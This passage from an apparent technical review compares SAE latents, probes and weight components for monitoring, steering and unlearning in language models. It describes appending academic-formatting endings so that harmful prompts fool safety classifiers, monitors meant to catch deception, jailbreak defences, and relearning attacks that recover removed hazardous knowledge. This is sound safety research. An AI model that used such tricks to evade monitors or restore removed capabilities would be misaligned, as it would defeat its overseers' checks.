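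Bricken and colleagues also showed that such a cue can fool a finished monitor. Their classifier on SAE latents relied on a latent for instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headings, which mostly accompanied harmless requests in the synthetic data. They wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both this classifier and the one on raw activations labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. They also derived endings from the most heavily weighted raw coordinates. These were mostly polite thanks in advance, and they fooled the classifiers far less often. An SAE can therefore help a builder find weaknesses even in a monitor that doesn't use one.

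Latents can also help find wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. They looked at sentences where the latent didn't match the label, and many of those labelled grammatical were actually ungrammatical. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, a classifier using just this latent matched the vote more often than a larger SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression. This makes sense, since a classifier with a single latent has little capacity to memorise individual mistakes.

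An SAE may not be necessary for any of this. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the sentences where plain logistic regression disagreed with the CoLA labels, and most of those were ungrammatical too. In another dataset, meant to separate human from AI-written text, an SAE latent for punctuation revealed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its strongest activations also pointed to punctuation. In both cases, however, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed their question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had also read through the data. Simple methods can evidently confirm a fault of this kind, but it is less clear whether they would alert a builder to it as readily as an SAE would. Nobody has tested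 this by giving two groups the same flawed datasets and only one of them an SAE.

Marks sees more value in removing a spurious cue once somebody has found it. Normally this takes new examples in which the cue appears without the concept, or the concept without the cue. With an SAE, a person can instead delete the latents that represent the cue and leave the rest. Marks and colleagues did this for a classifier that had come to rely on gender when guessing people's professions from short biographies. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too, so the demonstration was easier than it looked. However, this wouldn't work for a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

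The automatic descriptions of latents can be wrong. One latent in the 113-dataset study picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Reading the texts that activate a latent is safer than trusting its label.

The latents that stand out may also be accidents of one training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much deleting each one hurt the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained with a different random seed, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The cause is a few enormous activation values that put 97% of the variance in a single direction, which each SAE rebuilds from a different set of latents. The Gemma 2 models are less affected, and 87% to 92% of their top latents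 had a close match. Subtracting the dominant direction before training raised the share with a match to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Ranking latents by the difference between two classes may give more repeatable results than Delisle and Tan's method, but training or downloading a second SAE is a sensible check before changing a dataset because of a single latent.

### Weight components as monitors

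A monitor could check a weight component at every token by computing its readout, $v_c\cdot x$. For a matrix that reads the residual stream of VPD's small model, this takes 768 multiplications. A linear probe does the same calculation, so a probe on the same activation could learn any classifier that thresholds $v_c\cdot x$. Given enough labels, the trained probe should do at least as well as the component on data like its training data. The component could outperform the probe only where labels are scarce or the data shift. Researchers hoped SAE latents would do better in those cases too, but they mostly did not.

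Sharkey makes a separate argument, hoping to catch deception by watching which weights a model uses. But a high readout $v_c\cdot x$ doesn't show that the model is using a component. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a component in the second attention layer whose readout is high on most forms of linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". Its causal importance is usually high only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". The component helps the model look back for such a word, and has little effect on the output if there isn't one. A monitor based on the readout would flag "she is" as well as "there is".

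Causal importance is closer to what Sharkey has in mind, but VPD's large importance network needs activations from every layer, so it can't run until the model has finished its own computation. The network also processes a whole text together, so its score for one token may depend on later tokens. The score could then change as an answer grows, which would be awkward for a monitor that has to stop the answer halfway. One workaround is to train a small linear probe to imitate the importance score using only earlier tokens. This would be an ordinary probe with labels from VPD instead of people, and it might be useful for concepts that are hard to label. ASPD avoids the extra network by tying each component to an SAE latent, but monitoring a component then amounts to monitoring that latent.

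These arguments are untested so far. None of the probing studies above included weight components, and Bushnaq and colleagues used weight components to explain and edit a small model, not to monitor one. Weight Watch, a method for inspecting fine-tuned models, monitors directions taken from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, not from a parameter decomposition. A first test of components would take little work, because the 67-million-parameter model and its decomposition already exist. One could pick a few concepts that this model represents, use a small labelled set to find the best component for each, and compare that component on unfamiliar text with a linear probe, an SAE latent and a random direction at the same place in the model.

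## Steering a model's behaviour

Unlike monitoring, which only reads activations, steering changes them during a run so that the model does more or less of something, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering its users. In the largest comparisons, prompts and fine-tuning steer better than single latents, although activation dictionaries should suit the task because every latent comes with a direction to turn up or down. Supporters of SAEs have narrowed the gap, partly by choosing better latents and partly by changing the test.

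### Adding or clamping a direction

The simplest form of steering replaces the activation $x$ at one layer with

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

on every token, where $d$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The direction can be a latent's decoder direction, as in Golden Gate Claude, a difference of means, or a vector trained for the purpose.

Another option is to clamp a latent, which means holding its strength at a fixed value $\alpha$ whatever the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation, set the latent's strength $f_i$ to $\alpha$, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The other latents cancel out, which leaves

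$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

Clamping therefore adds less where the latent is already active. With $\alpha = 10$, if the latent has a strength of 8 on a token, clamping adds 2 to bring it to 10, whereas plain addition adds 10 to bring it to 18. Clamping the latent to zero removes its contribution.

The studies below steer at layers between about 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Steering much later can be less effective. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 46% of the latents tested at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model had too little effect at every strength tried, compared with 2.7% at layer 20. A setting that works for one concept may fail for another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a steering vector's effect varies with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer.

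### Strength against coherence

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples of how increasingly strong steering affects a model's answers. With a latent for alcohol turned up, a model asked how to say "good evening" in French answered correctly and then warned about excessive drinking. With a latent for China turned up, it listed sights in Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. At still higher strengths, a model may just repeat one word.

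Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the two effects separately. For each question they take one answer that shows the concept and a matching one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Suppose steering changes $P_+$ from 0.10 to 0.04 and $P_-$ from 0.30 to 0.01. Preference rises from −1.1 to 1.4, so the model now favours the concept. But utility falls from −0.4 to −2.9, because the model is now much less likely to give either sensible answer.

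In experiments by Xu and colleagues, preference rose roughly linearly at low steering strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction. They think strong steering pushes activations out of the region the model learned to handle in training. Their formulas fit the measured curves closely, but the one for preference has nine adjustable parameters, so the fit is only weak evidence for that explanation.

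### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) was the first large comparison of steering methods on open-ended text. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, taken from the published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, the supervised methods trained on 72 responses that included it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not, written by the model under study. For the prompting baseline, a language model turned the concept's name into an instruction, which went before the user's request.

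Each method then had to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. Five served to pick the best strength for that concept and five to score it. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), addressed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or 0 if any rating is 0. The French answer with the warning about drinking got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. The answer about Beijing got 0, because it ignored the instruction.

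| Method | Average steering score | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Concepts on which it beat the SAE latent | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (a trained low-rank edit of activations) | 0.741 | 0.777 | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.630 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
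| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.191 | – | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.186 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.108 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

Difference of means steers modestly better than SAE latents, while prompting and fine-tuning are far ahead of both. The last column shows that methods that detect a concept well can be poor at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labels to choose SAE latents greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

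It is harder to say whether the test is fair to SAEs. Every concept came from the description of a latent, so the dictionary always had a candidate latent, which should help. But when the automatic description is wrong, the rival methods train on the description while the latent steers towards something else. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base version, although they steered the chat version.

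### Latents that detect and latents that write

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. Some latents respond to a concept in the input, while others make the model write about it. A description based on the texts that activate a latent doesn't show which kind it is.

Their test starts by multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which shows the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the latent most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they turn the latent up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, the output score is approximately

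$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

One latent in Gemma 2, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the text collapsed into "school school school". Turning up another latent, which had an output score of 0.81 and whose tokens were forms of "hair", produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. Latents in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both.

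Arad and colleagues then reran the SAE part of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with high output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
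| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared in their rerun before any filtering, including three quarters of the rise at layer 31. They used different instructions and a different judge from AxBench, and they suggest that either could be responsible. They also averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's test answers before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench takes it for each answer. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2) and another does the opposite (0, 2, 2). Both score 0 in AxBench, but averaging the ratings first gives (1, 1, 2), which scores 1.2.

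In the paper's own set-up, filtering latents by output score raised the steering score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, which is good evidence that the output score helps. It doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with ReFT-r1 or LoRA, because their scores come from the original test and cover all the concepts, whereas the SAE score covers only concepts whose latents passed the filter. The latent for a particular concept that someone needs may fail. The output score suits concepts with characteristic words, such as hair, but it is less clear what it would measure for a tendency to flatter.

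Steering with several latents may work better than steering with one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Other latents with directions similar to a probe's steered about as well, possibly because the dictionary had split one concept among them.

### The May 2026 rebuttal

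Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They labelled latents with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums, instead of asking a language model for descriptions. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

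They clamped these latents in Gemma 2 9B, tried 20 strengths for each, and scored the answers on AxBench's scale. On several forums the result was close to AxBench's LoRA score, which is well above its score for difference of means. The improvement also appeared at layer 17, which they had not used to tune the method. Dropping the output score made little difference, so better labels account for most of the gain.

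The ranking against LoRA and difference of means still isn't fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun either method on the new topics. They did rerun prompting, and its score also rose, probably because "baseball" is an easier concept than many of AxBench's. LoRA might well have improved for the same reason. Keeping the 50 best pairs also tests the dictionary on topics it is known to represent well, while a safety team usually starts with a topic and has to use whatever latent exists. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe their use of a separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues say they did this too.

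Even on these topics, prompting stayed ahead overall, though the latents nearly matched it at getting the concept into the text. The method didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of controlled damage and recommend it more for research than for production. They do show that a well-labelled latent often causes what its label describes, which is useful for checking labels.

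### Counting more of the side effects

AxBench checks only whether a steered answer is fluent and relevant. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measures knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It plots each method's success at expressing the concept against the average of eleven kinds of damage.

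Every activation-steering method that beat prompting on success also did more damage. The best activation-steering method, A-PSR, trains a direction together with a gate that sets its strength on each token. On the 2B model, it raised the concept rating by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but lowered the relevance rating by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Difference of means raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. Neither SAE method improved the overall score by even 0.1 on that model.

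When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, prompting kept all of its overall gain and difference of means kept 46%. The steered concept usually still appeared, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

Activation steering has one advantage over prompting in these results. Its strength is adjustable, so it can push a concept further if the user accepts the resulting damage. Methods trained on examples generally had better trade-offs than those that take a direction straight from averages or a dictionary.

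### Using latents to resist jailbreaks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for SAE steering in safety. Its defence, CC-Delta, uses tens to hundreds of latents at once and selects them without reading their descriptions.

The researchers run the model on a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. They compare each latent's average strength between the two runs, using only the words of the request. These words are identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the context. They discard latents that differ in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect formatting, and use a statistical test to find which of the others shift consistently in one direction. They rank those by the size of the median shift relative to its spread and keep the top $n$.

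If $\Delta_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on the plain request minus its average strength inside the jailbreak, the defence adds

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen latents. For example, a latent that averages 3 on plain requests and 1 inside jailbreaks has $\Delta_i = 2$, so the defence turns it back up. The aim is for the model to process the request as it would have without the jailbreak, and refuse it.

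Assogba and colleagues tested this on four chat models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They chose the latents using five kinds of jailbreak, then tested on those five, seven others, and an adaptive attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers. The safety score measures how well the model avoids giving harmful help. Utility is the average of the scores for exam-style questions (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and fluency.

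| Defence | Kind | Result compared with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Difference of means | Worse trade-off on all four models |
| Linear-AcT | Shifts and rescales activations in every layer | Worse trade-off |
| Latent adversarial training | LoRA fine-tuning | Similar safety but lower utility on Llama; higher peak safety on the other three models |
| Circuit Breakers | LoRA fine-tuning | Fluency close to zero on three of the four models |

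CC-Delta preserved individual utility measures better than difference of means in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Its lead grew on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and it was also clearly ahead against the adaptive attack. Google DeepMind found the reverse for detection, where SAE probes did worse on new jailbreaks. Instruction following fell the most, roughly in proportion as safety rose, while MMLU scores hardly changed.

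The SAE seems to matter here. When the researchers built the difference-of-means vector from the words of the request alone, as CC-Delta does, increasing its strength no longer improved safety. Removing either the word matching or the statistical filter from CC-Delta also made its trade-off worse. However, the researchers didn't include a steering vector trained by gradient descent, which has done best in other comparisons. CC-Delta also has two settings to tune, the number of latents and the strength, while difference of means has only one.

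Once both settings are fixed, the sum is a single vector, so the company can compute it in advance and leave the SAE out of the deployed system. Adding the vector takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per token, which is 13 to 29 times faster than running the SAE. CC-Delta is therefore ordinary vector addition in deployment, and the dictionary's role is to filter what goes into the vector.

### Steering with differences between weights

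Weight arithmetic steers a model by changing its weights. One method is to scale the raw weight difference between a fine-tuned model and the original, which *First-Order Steering* (2026) calls a task vector, and add it to the original model's weights. But fine-tuning also changes style and format, and the task vector includes those changes.

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger's version therefore starts from two fine-tunes, one that encourages a behaviour and one that encourages its opposite. With weights $W_+$ and $W_-$, the steered model is

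$$W' = W + m\,(W_+ - W_-)$$

Suppose the first fine-tune changes the weights by $B + S$ and the second by $-B + S$, where $B$ is the change due to the behaviour and $S$ is the change due to a style common to both sets of training examples. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves $2B$. A positive $m$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative $m$ weakens it. Real changes won't separate this neatly, but the two fine-tunes serve the same purpose as the two groups of texts in a difference of means.

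This method uses raw weight differences rather than learned weight components, so its results can't show that parameter decomposition helps with steering. The equivalent method for parameter decomposition would turn a single weight component up or down while the model runs, but none of the comparisons in this section include it.

Xu and colleagues show how closely the two kinds of steering are related. A matrix with an offset $b$ computes $Wx + b$, and adding a steering vector to its output is the same as changing $b$. Changing the weights by $m\,\Delta W$ adds $m\,\Delta W x$, which depends on the input, so a weight change can respond to context. If $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$, for instance, the change adds nothing on tokens where $v \cdot x = 0$, while a steering vector adds the same vector to every token.

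In practice this flexibility helped little. Xu and colleagues trained weight updates and steering vectors on the same tasks, at one layer of each model, and adjusted the strength of each. They scaled single fine-tunes, not the difference between two. The table gives scores on ten AxBench concepts, using AxBench's scale. SPLIT is their training method, which rewards preference while protecting utility.

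| What the training changed | Gemma 2 9B, ordinary fine-tuning loss | Gemma 2 9B, SPLIT | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning loss | Qwen 2.5 7B, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole weight matrix | 1.45 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| A LoRA update | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| A steering vector | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

Trained steering vectors matched the weight updates on Gemma and matched or beat them on Qwen, with far fewer parameters to train. Difference of means, which needs no training, scored 1.06 and 1.00. On a personality test where guessing gives 50%, it reached 53% and 55%, while vectors trained with the ordinary loss reached 97% or more. For these tasks, the method used to find the direction mattered more than whether the researchers put it in the activations or the weights. The tasks mostly concern style and attitude, though, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether the same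 holds for complex reasoning over several turns or for safety-critical content.

Some methods convert between weight changes and activation changes. *First-Order Steering* turns weight updates into activation steering and reports better results than several existing steering methods. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) works out when an activation change can reproduce fine-tuning, and proposes training weights and activation changes together.

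### When a temporary change is enough

Both steering vectors and LoRA updates can be permanent or temporary. An operator can build a steering vector into the weights as an offset, or keep a LoRA update in a separate file and load it only when needed. A change mainly has to be permanent when outsiders have the weights. Otherwise, the operator can apply it to only some conversations, adjust its strength, and withdraw it as soon as something goes wrong.

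For a temporary change, a prompt is the best first choice because it has the best record and needs no access to activations. A steering vector is worth trying if the prompt isn't strong enough or users can talk the model out of following it. With a hundred or so labelled examples, training the vector is better than looking for a latent. A latent makes more sense when there are no labels and a published dictionary covers the model, or when a researcher wants to find out what the latent does. CC-Delta is also a reason to consider groups of latents for jailbreaks.

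The side effects are also a reason to choose changes that apply only when needed. Assogba and colleagues add their vector to every prompt, so the model follows instructions less well even on harmless requests. A company could instead screen requests with a probe and steer the model only on those the probe flags. Ordinary users would then rarely notice the damage, but the defence would fail against any jailbreak the probe missed.

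## Removing knowledge or a capability

Steering can stop a model from outputting information about bioweapons as long as its operator controls every run. Unlearning aims to remove that information from the model itself. Weight components should suit unlearning, but almost all the evidence so far comes from activation dictionaries, and the clearest result for weight components comes from an experiment on one very small model.

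### What counts as forgetting

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the standard definition of unlearning, which splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, which contains everything else. Exact unlearning produces the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining a large language model is too expensive, so researchers instead change the existing model until it behaves roughly as the retrained one would.

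This definition is hard to apply to dangerous knowledge, because nobody can list every training text that contributed to it. Researchers test for the knowledge instead, most often with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. Its scores on harmless biology questions and on general exams such as MMLU should not change.

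The knowledge should also stay lost after brief retraining. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a test that fine-tunes the model on text about the forgotten subject, after removing everything that answers the test questions. Suppose a model used to know ten facts about a virus and gets all ten wrong after unlearning. If fine-tuning on other facts about the virus brings back eight, those eight must have survived in the weights, because the new text didn't contain them. Fine-tuning on the answers themselves would show less, since the model could learn them again. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) similarly uses SAE latents to try to restore features inside the model, because tests of its outputs can't distinguish a deleted feature from a suppressed one.

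The usual baseline, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a fixed random direction, while activations on ordinary text stay close to the original ones. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also describes subtracting a task vector for the unwanted behaviour, and a refinement that uses singular value decomposition to subtract only the harmful parts of that vector.

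### Clamping latents during a run

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried using activation dictionaries to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma chat models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They picked latents that were often active on bioweapons text and rarely on Wikipedia, and set each one to a fixed negative value whenever it became active. They tested only the WMDP biology questions that the original model got right under all 24 orderings of the answer options, so the original model scores 100%.

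In one example, a latent for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero changed nothing. Setting it to about −20 made the model switch from the correct answer, A, to C, with a probability above 0.99 on C. A model that had lost the fact should have become unsure, so this looks more like swapping one belief for another. Farrell and colleagues say it isn't clear whether removing knowledge or changing a belief is easier to achieve, or which is more desirable.

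With 10 to 20 latents, Farrell and colleagues could remove about as much knowledge as RMU did. Their method hurt the model more than RMU on unrelated exam questions but less on general web text. To test whether the latents' directions mattered, they pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents instead. Unlearning became much worse on the newer model but worked just as well on the older one, which suggests that in the older model the encoder was detecting biology and the push was merely disrupting the model. RMU may work partly in the same way. Farrell and colleagues report that Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge from an RMU-treated model by removing a single direction from its activations.

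Like other kinds of steering, a clamp doesn't change the weights, so anyone who downloads them can get the original answers back. On a company's own servers, the clamp controls access to the knowledge but doesn't remove it.

Later methods reduced the side effects by clamping only when the whole text seems to concern the forbidden subject. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which measures the share of a text's tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active. If that share is above a threshold, DSG clamps the chosen latents on every token of the text. About 5% of ordinary texts exceed the threshold. The table shows WMDP biology scores for Gemma 2 2B, again on questions the original model always gets right, for settings that kept at least 99% of its MMLU score.

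| Method | WMDP biology score |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 99.4% |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% |
| RMU | 50.0% |
| DSG | 29.6% |

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports that a modified clamp preserved safe knowledge better than RMU and the original method. On MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, DSG cut correct answers about the targeted material by 95% or more. It cut word-for-word recitation by only about 44%, so it would address a copyright holder's concerns less well.

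Muhamed and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning on the WMDP biology test questions for ten epochs. The RMU model quickly regained its score and ended up scoring higher than the fine-tuned original. The original model's score rose only slowly when DSG was switched on again after the fine-tuning. Running DSG during the fine-tuning as well kept the score near chance until about the seventh epoch. This is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on the company's servers, where customers can't remove the clamp. The result isn't evidence that the model has forgotten anything, because DSG never changed the weights.

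*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, a system that blocks answers without trying to change what the model knows. ARIA trains a linear classifier on how often and how strongly each latent is active, and makes the model reply "I don't know" when the classifier fires. On two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the WMDP cybersecurity score fell from about 32% to zero, while MMLU fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. With ARIA in place, the cybersecurity score stayed at 0.25% or below after attacks that included further fine-tuning.

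These scores overstate how much knowledge was removed. Guessing gives 25%, so the models had little knowledge to remove, and on Gemma the weight-changing baselines had already reached 25–27%. A score of zero shows only that the model declines to answer. ARIA and the baselines all did badly on a measure from the TOFU benchmark, which tests models on questions about invented authors and compares their answers with those of a model that never read about them. ARIA scored 0.01% out of a possible 100%, and the baselines scored 1.4–3.7%.

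ARIA is effectively a monitor that triggers a refusal, so a linear probe on raw activations is an obvious alternative, but Li and colleagues' main comparison includes only methods that change weights. Some of their classifier's false alarms also came from a latent for irrelevant openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity training examples.

### Using latents to change the weights

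A dictionary can also guide a permanent change to a model's weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025) selects latents that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. It then trains a LoRA update that weakens those latents on the hazardous text. Two other loss terms keep the model's activations close to the original on the harmless text and on a few fluent sentences about the field. The SAE is needed only for training, and the result is an ordinary set of weights.

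The table compares CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains the model to treat the forgotten concept as it would a harmless one. The researchers tried 200 settings for each method. Scores on hazardous material should fall to 25%, and scores on harmless material should stay at their original level.

| Model and questions | Original | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hazardous biology | 68.3% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 30.9% |
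| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless biology | 76.8% | 62.2% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, hazardous biology | 55.3% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, harmless biology | 55.3% | 40.5% | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hazardous cybersecurity | 41.0% | 30.8% | 33.7% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless computer science | 54.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, hazardous cybersecurity | 33.9% | 28.9% | 28.7% | 27.3% |
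| Gemma 2 2B, harmless computer science | 39.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

CRISP removes about as much of the target knowledge as RMU and does less damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects, most clearly in biology. The CRISP model also writes better about those subjects. When the two models were given a harmless sentence about viral replication to continue, the RMU model began repeating words, while the CRISP model's text stayed readable. CRISP's training includes fluent sentences and RMU's doesn't, which may explain some of the difference in writing.

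Ashuach and colleagues also combine forgetting, retention and fluency into an overall score, and CRISP always scores higher than the methods they compare it with. But in the Gemma cybersecurity test, the original model scores 52.6 and the CRISP model 49.0, so a model can score higher with no unlearning at all.

They leave resistance to deliberate extraction of the knowledge for future work. This gap is somewhat worrying because the loss falls whenever the chosen latents of one particular SAE become less active. Fine-tuning could achieve part of that reduction by moving the knowledge to directions those latents don't read.

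PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, involves no gradient training. Because an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' write directions $w_i$, the researchers can apply an SAE trained on such outputs to the write directions themselves, to find out which latents each neuron contributes to. They look for latents whose directions promote words about the target concept, such as Harry Potter, and check them by hand. For each neuron that strongly contributes to any of them, they replace $w_i$ with

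$$\bar{w}_i = \sum_{f \notin F} m_f\,d_f \;-\; \mu \sum_{f \in F} \hat{m}_f\,d_f$$

where $m_f$ is the strength of latent $f$ in $w_i$, $d_f$ is its decoder direction, and $F$ contains the concept's latents to which this neuron contributes strongly. The number $\hat{m}_f$ is the latent's greatest strength in any neuron, and $\mu$ sets how hard the edit pushes against it. Each replacement also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error, so the method leaves most neurons alone.

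Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two chat models, one concept at a time. They compared PISCES with ELM, RMU and two methods for editing individual facts, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Figures in the table are percentages of the original model's score. The relearning test is Deeb and Roger's, with the answers removed from the training text.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: concept | Similar subjects | Concept after relearning | Llama 3.1 8B: concept | Similar subjects | Concept after relearning |
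|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

Before relearning, PISCES's lead over the best rival is within the margin of error. After relearning, it has a clear advantage on Llama, where every other method lost nearly all its effect. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning equally well, but it had also cut the model's MMLU score to 57% of the original, compared with 97% for PISCES, so the MEMIT-edited model may just have been too damaged to recover.

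PISCES still falls well short of deleting knowledge. On Llama, fine-tuning on text that didn't contain the answers raised the score from 8% to 65% of the original, so much of the knowledge must have survived. The edit doesn't touch attention, which may also store facts, and it can remove only what the SAE has captured. It worked best on concepts with clean latents, such as golf and baseball, and less well on uranium. For one concept on Gemma, PISCES used about a fifth of RMU's compute, not counting training the SAEs.

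### Removing German with one number

In August 2026, a researcher at Goodfire used weight components to destroy the ability of VPD's 67-million-parameter model to predict German. The edit only rescales components that VPD had already found. For one component, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + (s-1)\,u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Setting $s=1$ leaves the matrix unchanged, $s=0$ deletes the component, and a negative $s$ reverses its effect. Training adjusts $s$ to raise the loss on German text to 10.83 nats, the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on English.

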